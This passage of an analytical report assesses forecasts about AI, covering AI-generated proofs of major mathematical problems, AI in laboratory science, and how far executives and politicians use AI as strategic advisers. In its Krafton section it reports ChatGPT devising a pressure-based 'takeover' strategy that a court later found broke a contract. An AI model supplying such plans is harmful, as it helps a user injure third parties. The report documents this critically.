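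| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (median) | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 | 20% by 2030, and 60% by 2040, that AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assists (medians) | As above |
| Benjamin Todd, around 2025 | 7% by December 2027 for a similar result | As above |
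| Metaculus, mid-November 2026 | A solution to the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035 | Levent Alpöge and Claude announced a proof on November 20, 2026 |

Some of these forecasts were worse than others. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The expert panel also disagreed widely. Tetlock and Karger report that a quarter of the experts gave a 50% or higher chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. The panel's question was also easier than the one AI Impacts asked, because AI assistance counted.

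The 2054 date is harder to excuse. The previous round's estimate of 27 years implied about 2050, so if the two figures are comparable, the date moved later during a year of rapid progress. The Metaculus date may not reflect what users expected at the time because, as Mowshowitz points out, many don't keep their forecasts up to date. He thinks they really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

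OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October, the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and in December a Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. These results make it less likely that the one early success was luck. Steinhardt's 50% now looks too low as well, because models are proving statements that nobody had managed to prove, and the theorems in a combinatorics journal have already been proved by someone.

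### Why people expected it later

Todd gives two reasons for his 7%. He didn't expect models to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, as quickly as they did. He also expected a larger gap between solving problems like those and having a new insight.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned, illustrates the second reason. Epoch extended trends in benchmark scores, which works only for tasks on which AI has begun to improve. A task with no visible trend can therefore look much further away than it is. Epoch's example of a task with little improvement so far was to "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem". This was a fair description at the time, and Epoch didn't say that such theorems were out of reach.

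Others thought that the current paradigm couldn't do this work. Seven weeks before OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof, Sutton claimed that training mainly on human data can't yield new knowledge. He might reply that reinforcement learning, which he favors, did the important part. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast an advance of this kind in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

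In discussing the claims of company leaders, Tetlock and Karger quote expert panelists' reasons for expecting slow progress. One panelist wrote that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years. Another expected bottlenecks to appear wherever AI had not yet helped. Several distrusted company leaders whose earlier promises had failed. These are decent reasons to expect a slow effect on the economy, but most have little bearing on mathematics, where the researcher needs no factory, permit or patient.

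Informed opinion also went out of date within months. In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper but could help an expert who was stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025). In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models at "about the level of a contest problem" (recounted in The Algorithmic Bridge).

On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, though people improved on it substantially within weeks. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest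 math breakthrough yet*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

Aaronson reports in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model solved ten more open problems in August. One was to determine how quickly the chance of winning a game falls when players who share quantum particles must win many copies of it at once. Yuen (2026) spent a couple of years on this problem as a graduate student, and describes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* how it felt to see it solved.

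The same month, Schneier accepted in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) that models were producing results at the level of PhD researchers, but said they were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The first Millennium Prize problem came the following month.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water or air, treating it as continuous rather than as separate molecules. The prize question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time.

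People had already done much of the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain. They built an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved flow driven by a smooth outside force. Added together, the layers produce a singularity, but the combined force is no longer smooth, and the prize version of the problem requires a smooth one. The remaining step was to find a cascade whose combined force stays smooth.

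OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company reached its result. On September 1, after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, its staff assigned groups of AI agents to all the open ones. On Navier–Stokes, they told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a counterexample.

The agents also received easier problems as a warm-up, including one on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a singularity in these equations with no outside force acting on the fluid. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others.

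After 88 hours, the agents found the answer, a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equations grow without limit near the center, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth and the total energy finite.

GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so a person or an AI has to compare the two. People usually do this, but Anthropic acknowledged in its November paper on VP ≠ VNP that the match "was judged only by AI readers", as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes.

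People therefore chose the problem, supplied the general strategy through earlier publications, and directed the effort. The agents found the construction and proved that it works. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Calling the work collaborative seems right, although most mathematicians also build on strategies that others began.

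A dispute over credit makes the evidence a little harder to interpret. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent most of a year on closely related problems, with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. They announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster seemed to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from the work the pair did on its systems. If so, the model might have learned part of its method from their unpublished attempts.

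OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It adds that the proofs differ significantly, and that the pair's Euler result includes an outside force while OpenAI's does not. That difference is fairly good evidence of independent work, at least on the Euler problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November the pair announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

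### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

AI's first attempt at this problem came in the summer of 2026, when Jarred Sumner posed it to an unreleased Claude model. The model didn't solve it, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this result an unintended byproduct of the request. The resulting paper, by Claude (2026), credits Sumner with guiding the investigation and its author, Claude, with the argument and its verification.

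Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged in August that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. Anthropic may have been right, because the proof that came three months later derives from a different method.

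That method is Stepanov's, which mathematicians use to show that certain equations have few solutions. The trick is to build a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so m times over, meaning that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

number of solutions ≤ D / m

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians had already used the method to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for simpler number systems. It seemed useless for the ordinary whole numbers, because a repeated zero involves derivatives, and whole numbers can't be differentiated.

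In an account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with the decisive suggestion, which was to replace repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a very symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or 1,000 for primes up to a million.

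Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, to November 16. So a mathematician at one company was building on work another company's AI had produced a few weeks earlier.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the final theorem uses the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's public library, so Alpöge had not proved an easier statement instead. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes rerunning the checks at the University of Waterloo. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and so did a second kernel that other programmers had written independently. On November 25, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of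 the original length, which six kernels accepted.

At the time of the release, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. People rarely announce a proof when they haven't mastered large parts of it, so this suggests that much of the mathematics came from Claude, though it doesn't show that Claude could have started without him.

The invariant subspace problem is a cleaner case. The question is whether every bounded linear operation on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, like ordinary space) must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An internal Claude model built one that doesn't. Anthropic credits its researchers only with reading the argument, confirming it and improving the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reran the Lean proof,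 which has only 3,753 lines, through three independent checkers. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already written a guide to the construction. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in a more general kind of space in the 1980s, so here too people had already shown that the answer could be no.

### What is public about the systems

The results would support the commenter if one of these companies had secretly made a bigger breakthrough than the transformer, and the companies publish too little to rule this out.

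OpenAI says the Navier–Stokes model was an internal model, "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", that had been in training since August 28. It says the model behind the Erdős result was a new general-purpose reasoning model. Anthropic describes the systems behind its August and December results as unreleased or internal research versions of Claude.

Neither company has disclosed the size, training data or architecture of these models, so outsiders can't confirm that they are transformers. The companies also haven't disclosed how much of the training consisted of mathematics or what the reinforcement learning rewarded.

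The parts of the system that OpenAI describes look like the current paradigm on a very large scale. The agents received written prompts, ran code, read a stored copy of the internet and sent each other 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes. They produced about 130 billion tokens on that problem alone, and Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Developers were already getting models with fixed weights to write at length, search among many attempts and pass notes.

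Two details could point the other way. OpenAI refers to a "step change" in the new model's performance, but such a jump doesn't require a new kind of method, and reasoning models achieved one without a new architecture. OpenAI's staff also switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. This would resemble continual learning only if the extra training had used what the agents were discovering, and OpenAI doesn't say that it did.

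A hidden breakthrough also fits the order of events poorly. Models went from solving contest problems in January to producing an important disproof in May and solving ten more open problems at the start of August, all before the training run that OpenAI singles out. The companies also kept pace with each other, and both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. If a hidden breakthrough was responsible, either both companies had made it in secret, or one had and the other did almost as well without it. News does leak between laboratories, so the first possibility isn't absurd, but steady improvement of known methods is a simpler explanation.

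### Sciences that need experiments

A computer can check a proof in hours, but a test in biology or medicine may take months, and thousands of AI agents can't make cells grow or patients recover any faster. If each idea needs a 12-week trial and depends on the result of the one before, researchers can test about four ideas a year.

Epoch AI based its 2030 forecast on this difference. It expected desk research to flourish, including software, mathematics and the early stages of molecular biology, and physical work to advance proportionally less. It thought that, under current rules, AI was unlikely to have contributed to any drug approved by 2030, because those drugs were already in development.

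Epoch's forecast for mathematics was too cautious, though Epoch presented its examples as a minimum. Its examples for 2030 included AI that helps mathematicians turn proof sketches into checkable code, and GPT-6 Astra did this for an entire Millennium Prize proof in September 2026. Epoch's forecast about drugs will probably hold up better, because faster thinking doesn't remove the need for clinical trials.

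The expert panel's forecasts for medicine follow a similar pattern. The panel forecast the share of revenue from newly approved American drugs that would come from drugs discovered with recent AI methods. The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Superforecasters, usually the more cautious group, expected 45% in 2040.

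The best-documented discoveries so far are modest compared with the proofs. In June 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI software had helped choose both the drug's target protein and the molecule itself. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 milliliters in patients on the highest single dose and fallen by an average of 20 in those on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the difference could shrink in a larger trial. The trial is also a poor test of the commenter's claim, because Insilico had designed the software for finding drugs, much as DeepMind had designed AlphaFold for proteins.

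In May 2025, the nonprofit FutureHouse presented Robin, a set of agents built on general language models. Robin came closer to what the commenter described. It searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating the disease by helping certain cells in the eye clear away debris. People carried out the experiments, and Robin analyzed the results and suggested what to try next. It eventually proposed ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. The process was recognizably scientific, with a hypothesis, a test and a revision, but the evidence came from cells in a dish, and researchers had studied related drugs in such cells before.

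Claims that a hypothesis is new need particular care. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread among very different bacteria, but had not yet published their answer, which was that the DNA borrows tails from a variety of viruses. Early in 2025 Google gave the same question to its AI co-scientist, a system built on its Gemini models, and within two days the system had ranked their answer first. It later emerged that the system had access to an earlier paper by the same group that contained much of the idea.

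In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Automation like this could ease the shortage of experiments. The result was a better recipe, which is hard to call a new idea in biology.

The most prominent physics results of November 2026 were theoretical. VentureBeat describes an 83-page paper by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, who worked with GPT-6 Astra on a quantum theory of gravity. Other physicists dispute the work, and no program can determine whether nature behaves as the theory requires. Another project addressed how to define the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, on a grid of points. Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof, but Craig calls the result an answer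 more in principle than in practice.

### Was the first prediction wrong?

The answer depends on what "roughly the way humans do it" means in *2023 in AI predictions*.

On one reading, which concerns the result, AI invents as humans do if a system not built for one narrow subtask produces new work that experts would admire from a person. By that standard, the prediction has almost certainly failed, because the unit distance disproof and the invariant subspace counterexample were original and important, and came from models that their makers describe as general. The prediction could still hold only if those models relied on an undisclosed breakthrough.

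The same models can also write software, help with physics and discuss history, which weakens the objection that heavy reinforcement learning on mathematics is itself narrow training. If mathematics doesn't count as "science and technology", the best evidence is excluded, and Robin and some disputed or partial results in physics aren't enough to refute the prediction on their own.

The other reading concerns the process. A human scientist notices something odd, decides it is worth years of effort, and gets better at the subject with each failure. The AI results match this only in part. Staff at OpenAI picked the problem and moved the agents around. The agents wrote 130 billion tokens, which would take one person about 2,200 years to read at eight hours a day. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the agents kept what they learned in their notes and messages, not in their weights.

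The differences are smaller if we compare the agents with a whole research community. Mathematicians also divide up work, share partial results and abandon most of their attempts, and hundreds of them worked on fluid equations in the 90 years this question was open. Claude's August result was even partly accidental in a way scientists would recognize, since Claude failed at one problem and found something useful about another. Still, no published case shows an AI choosing its own question in a laboratory science, forming a new concept to explain what it saw, and confirming it by experiment, so the prediction remains open on the process reading.

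The commenter's wording favors the first reading. The commenter contrasts the human way with "narrow training/design for a specific subtask", which makes generality the main point, and "roughly" allows for some difference in method. The first prediction sets no limit on data, unlike the last four, so it would be odd to add one now. It is therefore much more likely to be wrong than right, although a strict judge who wanted discoveries outside mathematics could reasonably wait before ruling.

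## Expert-level advice: what was forecast and what is known of its use

The commenter's second and third predictions are that, without a breakthrough, executives (75% confidence) and politicians (72%) will not routinely use AI as a "full-fledged advisor" on strategy. Unlike a mathematical discovery, these milestones depend on use as well as quality. How good the advice is, how often people ask for it, and what they use it for can change at very different speeds.

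### Turning the predictions into tests

Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) defines a strategic decision as a high-impact choice that commits significant resources, carries significant risk and affects long-term performance, such as entering a market or buying a company. The commenter set no thresholds for the rest, so the tests below involve some judgment.

| Part of the milestone | A possible test |
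|---|---|
| Quality | AI and experienced professionals advise on the same decisions with the same information, before anyone knows the outcomes, and the AI's advice turns out at least as well |
| Routine use | In a survey that verifies who its respondents are, more than half of senior executives (or of ministers and legislators) say they consulted AI on most of their strategic decisions in the past year |
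| Role | The user describes the situation and asks what to do, and the answer sometimes changes the decision |

The role of the advice is the hardest part to observe, because people don't always know what changed their minds. An experiment can get around this by comparing people who saw the advice with people who didn't. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) does this with clinicians treating simulated patients. It counts how often clinicians chose a treatment the AI had mentioned, one close to it, or something else, and compares this with the choices of clinicians who had no AI. This would be hard to do with real mergers, but business schools could do it with realistic cases.

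The need for the first test is also debatable, because the commenter's wording doesn't strictly require the advice to be good. "Full-fledged" suggests that it should be, but an executive who asks a mediocre chatbot about every major decision and follows its recommendations is using it as an adviser.

### How good the advice is

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports the most direct comparison in strategy between language models and human forecasters. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read the results. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders (30 × 29 = 870 comparisons), and picked the one it predicted would raise more. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking and waited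 for the campaigns to close. They gave the same comparison task to 346 managers, and three investors with MBAs ranked all the projects under supervision.

The human forecasters' rankings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45 with the actual results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of the 435 pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster.

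This is good evidence that a 2025 model could judge some business prospects better than these people could, but the comparison group may have been weak. The managers came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and three investors are too few to represent their profession. The task was also narrower than advising a company. Everyone worked from the same public information, whereas an executive knows which supplier is about to fail and which colleague will resist a plan. Much of strategy also goes beyond choosing the likely winner from a list, including thinking of options that aren't on it.

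Good forecasts don't always lead to good decisions. Csaszar and colleagues found that teams combining people and AI did no better than the best model alone. They also describe an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem, but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate. José Parra-Moyano and colleagues reported another experiment in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2025. They asked more than 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then let half consult ChatGPT and the other half talk to each other. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their predictions were less accurate than the other group's.

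An earlier trial tested advice against business results. In 2023 Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random selection of 640 Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp. On average it made no difference to revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been struggling did about 8% worse. Models have improved a lot since then, but trials that measure business results are the right kind of test and are still rare. A company could repeat this one with larger firms and current models.

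Medicine has more evidence, partly because the correct diagnosis usually becomes known. In June 2025 Microsoft tested a system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order before giving a diagnosis. Its best version was right 85.5% of the time. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20% on the cases they attempted, but they weren't allowed to consult colleagues, books or the internet, which most doctors would do with such unusual patients.

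A study in Nairobi tested something closer to everyday advice. OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health gave some clinicians an assistant that reviewed their notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Over almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. The share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not clearly differ between the two groups.

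The testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialist products with practicing lawyers on about 200 legal research questions in October 2025. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Graders compared the answers with a reference answer, so the test measures whether the research was sound, not whether a client would have won.

AI systems from 2025 matched or beat professionals several times on questions with a definite answer, usually under conditions that favored the AI. There is much less evidence about advice on what an organization should do, and it suggests that the benefit depends heavily on who uses the advice.

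### What executives report

Surveys can make the second prediction look false or nowhere near false, depending on what they count. UNLEASH describes a 2023 IBM study of 3,000 chief executives and other business leaders, in which 43% of the chief executives said they already used generative AI for decisions. That was several months before the commenter wrote, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Few people would say that generative AI was already a full-fledged adviser to those chief executives.

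The most careful recent survey is *Firm Data on AI* (2026) by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, who worked with teams at the American, British and German central banks and an Australian university. In the American and British surveys, staff recruited unpaid participants by telephone to confirm their positions. This matters because earlier research cited in the paper found that as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of such groups can be impostors.

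Many of the other surveys come from organizations that sell something related to AI. Capgemini is a consulting company. Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of chief executives by IBM, which sells AI systems. *Leaders use AI mainly for routine tasks, survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey by the training companies General Assembly and EZRA. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025?* summarizes a fourth survey, a joint project of the Wharton business school and a marketing consultancy.

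| Source | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at Wharton | More than 800 senior leaders at large companies, 2025 | Any use | 82% weekly, 46% daily |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any use in a typical working week | More than two-thirds, with an average of 1.5 hours a week |
| Business Today | Chief executives, 2026 | Being comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input | 64% |
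| Lagonsin | More than 500 leaders in the US and UK, 2026 | Particular tasks | 69% search for information, 27% plan for scenarios |
| Capgemini Research Institute | 500 top executives, August to September 2025 | Use at several stages of strategic decisions, as standard practice | 17%, plus 42% who use it only for isolated decisions |

The figure falls from 82% to 17% as the definition gets closer to what the commenter described, and 17% may still be too high. Capgemini counted every kind of AI, including older software that predicts sales or costs, and asked separately about its main role. For 29% of all respondents, AI mainly extended or challenged their strategic thinking. For most of the rest, it mainly did research or helped with documents and emails. If the 29% share also held among the 17% who use AI as standard practice, about 5% of the sample would both use it that way and use it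 mainly as a thinking partner (0.17 × 0.29). The true overlap is probably larger, because the heaviest users are likely to be the ones who use AI for more ambitious work, but it can't exceed 17%.

The average of 1.5 hours a week is only about 3% of a 50-hour week, and Yotzov and colleagues found that a quarter of executives didn't use AI at all. But the low average is weak evidence about whether executives consult AI on strategic decisions, because these are infrequent and an hour and a half would be plenty of time to discuss one with a chatbot. Executives may also understate their use. Capgemini cites an SAP study in which 54% of senior leaders admitted to hiding their AI habits.

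When AI contradicts them, 39% of Capgemini's respondents say they go through their reasoning with it to reach a better decision, 16% say they overrule it, and 1% say they simply follow it. The 1% shouldn't count against AI, since few executives simply obey their human advisers either. What the 39% describe sounds much more like talking with an adviser than running a search. However, these figures are based on what respondents say they tend to do, not on observations of their behaviour.

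Some companies have gone further. The investment firm General Atlantic has added a non-voting AI called Ada to its five-person investing committee. Ada draws on 45 years of deal records, and its conclusions match the committee's 80% to 90% of the time. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, uses AI to grade draft strategies and recommend improvements. Both examples come from Capgemini's report, which features AI enthusiasts.

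The best-documented case went badly. Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, had bought the American studio Unknown Worlds and promised up to $250 million more if sales were high enough. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that when Krafton projected in May 2025 that most of this would probably come due, its chief executive feared looking like a "pushover". He consulted ChatGPT, in the judge's words, "to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy" (Fortune, 2026).

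The chatbot proposed combining legal and financial pressure with softer incentives. According to the law firm Stites & Harbison's *Buyer’s Use of AI Backfires*, Krafton then followed the plan, locking the studio's leaders out of its publishing platform, dismissing them and installing its own people on the board. In March 2026 the court ruled that Krafton had broken the contract (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026, *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*). The court reinstated the studio's chief executive and gave the studio more time to earn the money.

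Krafton's chief executive used ChatGPT as an adviser rather than a search engine. He described a problem, received a plan and acted on it. The case clearly meets the test for role, but the advice clearly failed the test for quality, at least on this occasion. A single case can't show how common such use is, and the public knows about this one only because it ended in court.

### What is known about politicians

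Most of the evidence about politicians comes from individual cases, most of which involve looking things up. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

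Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, came closer to the commenter's description in August 2025, when he said he used AI "quite often" for a second opinion. He said he asked it what others had done, for example, and whether the government should think the complete opposite. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) adds that other members of his cabinet used AI in their daily work. Kristersson seems to have sought advice from AI routinely. But his spokesperson said he didn't enter sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, and without such information AI can't help much with a prime minister's hardest decisions.

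The case with the highest stakes is also the least certain. *TIME* reported in October 2026 that Donald Trump had spent hours questioning Elon Musk's chatbot Grok in the Oval Office in December 2025. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would probably celebrate. American forces captured him in January 2026, and people did celebrate.

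The account depends on an unnamed official who was present, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation. Any newspaper reader could have given Grok's answer about Maduro, so its accuracy reveals little about the quality of the advice. Trump has told reporters he uses AI but declined to explain how.

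In South Korea, President Lee Jae Myung published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his side of a dispute over who should attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. Na Kyung-won, an opposition legislator, then asked Gemini about the same issue and received a warning about political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he wanted. If a question's wording can change the answer that much, a politician can use AI to justify a decision already made, which is different from using it to search or get advice.

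Outsiders cannot easily tell these uses apart. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was asked how anyone could know whether a president was in control or merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. She answered in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026) that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use", and that powerful people need others around them who hold them to account.

### Why use can come long after good advice, or long before it

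Even an excellent AI adviser may go unused for years. In Capgemini's survey, 71% of executives worried about legal and security exposure and 69% about having to explain a decision that AI had influenced. If a decision goes wrong, an executive can show the board a famous consulting firm's report, but a chatbot's answer doesn't yet offer the same protection. Confidentiality is another obstacle. The law firm Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's chats may not be protected the way conversations with a lawyer are, so opponents in a lawsuit may be able to read them. House Judiciary Democrats (2026) argue that the White House's prompts on official business are presidential records, which it must preserve by law.

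Some of these worries are fading. In a survey of 2,360 executives by the consulting firm BCG (2026), 53% ranked data privacy and cybersecurity among their top three AI risks, down 12 percentage points in a year, and 41% named a lack of control or understanding of AI decisions, down 7 points.

People may also rely on AI before that reliance is justified. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports on a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, conducted by the media company Charter. A third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment, about twice the share among other employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, calls this pattern "cognitive offloading". Some of that trust may be justified, given how the managers did in the Kickstarter study.

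Misplaced trust in AI advice can lead to bad decisions. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at BCG a business case designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. In 2026, according to press reports that the House Democrats cite, the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report whose author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Leaders may also consult an adviser routinely even if the adviser is unreliable. In the 1980s, Nancy Reagan regularly had an astrologer help choose the timing of the president's trips and speeches.

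The date when executives or politicians start to use AI routinely is weak evidence of whether the technology needed a breakthrough. Suppose that models from 2026 already give expert advice, but boards wait ten years for courts to settle who is liable, and a breakthrough happens in the meantime. The prediction would come true even though expert advice never required the breakthrough. Or suppose that executives come to depend on flattering, mediocre advice by 2028. The prediction would fail on a literal reading, although really good advice might still require a breakthrough.

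People are divided about the value of such help. In the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 36.9% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Another 39% of the public expected people to become worse at them. The question was about people's own decision-making, not the quality of AI advice, so someone could expect superb AI advisers and still answer "worse" because they think people who always ask AI will forget how to decide for themselves.

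### Verdicts on predictions two and three

The prediction about executives is still open, but it will probably turn out to be wrong. By the stricter definition, at most about one executive in six was using AI this way in late 2025, far short of a majority. Still, some were already doing so with ordinary chatbots, and the main obstacles they named were legal concerns, organizational problems and lack of trust. Better record-keeping, private versions of the software and a few court decisions could remove many of these obstacles without any change to the transformer. Capgemini's respondents expected the share of active users to rise from 17% to 38% within one to three years, still a minority. IBM (2026) also includes AI agents that suggest "strategic pivots" in its description of 2030, not of the present.

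A repeat of the central banks' survey could settle the question of routine use if it asked executives whether they had sought a recommendation from AI on their last major decision, and whether the recommendation had changed that decision. If most had sought one, a good share said it had changed their decision, and no breakthrough had occurred, the prediction would have failed. The prediction would be better supported if companies gave current models full access to their files, compared them with human consultants over several years, and found that the models' advice kept failing for the same reason, such as being unable to learn from the results of earlier advice.

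The prediction about politicians is also unresolved and more likely wrong than right, but the evidence is weaker. Kristersson's description of his own habits comes closest to a confirmed example, and one prime minister's use doesn't make the practice routine among politicians. Politicians have more reason than executives to avoid AI, because opponents can use a single published answer against them, as happened to Lee. They also have more reason to hide their use, so the milestone could be reached years before anyone could show that it had been. Anonymous surveys of legislators and ministers would help, but chat records would be better evidence because they show whether a politician asked for facts, for arguments to support a decision already made, or for advice on what to do.

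## Extrapolating trends, and what happens to a trend when methods change

Many forecasts that give a date for an AI milestone extrapolate a trend. The forecaster picks a measure of ability that has been rising steadily, fits a curve to it, decides which level would count as the milestone, and reads off the date when the curve reaches that level. The forecaster never has to say how the progress will happen, which is convenient because nobody can describe an invention in advance. But this also makes the method poorly suited to judging whether a milestone needs an invention.

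### Reading a date off the time horizon

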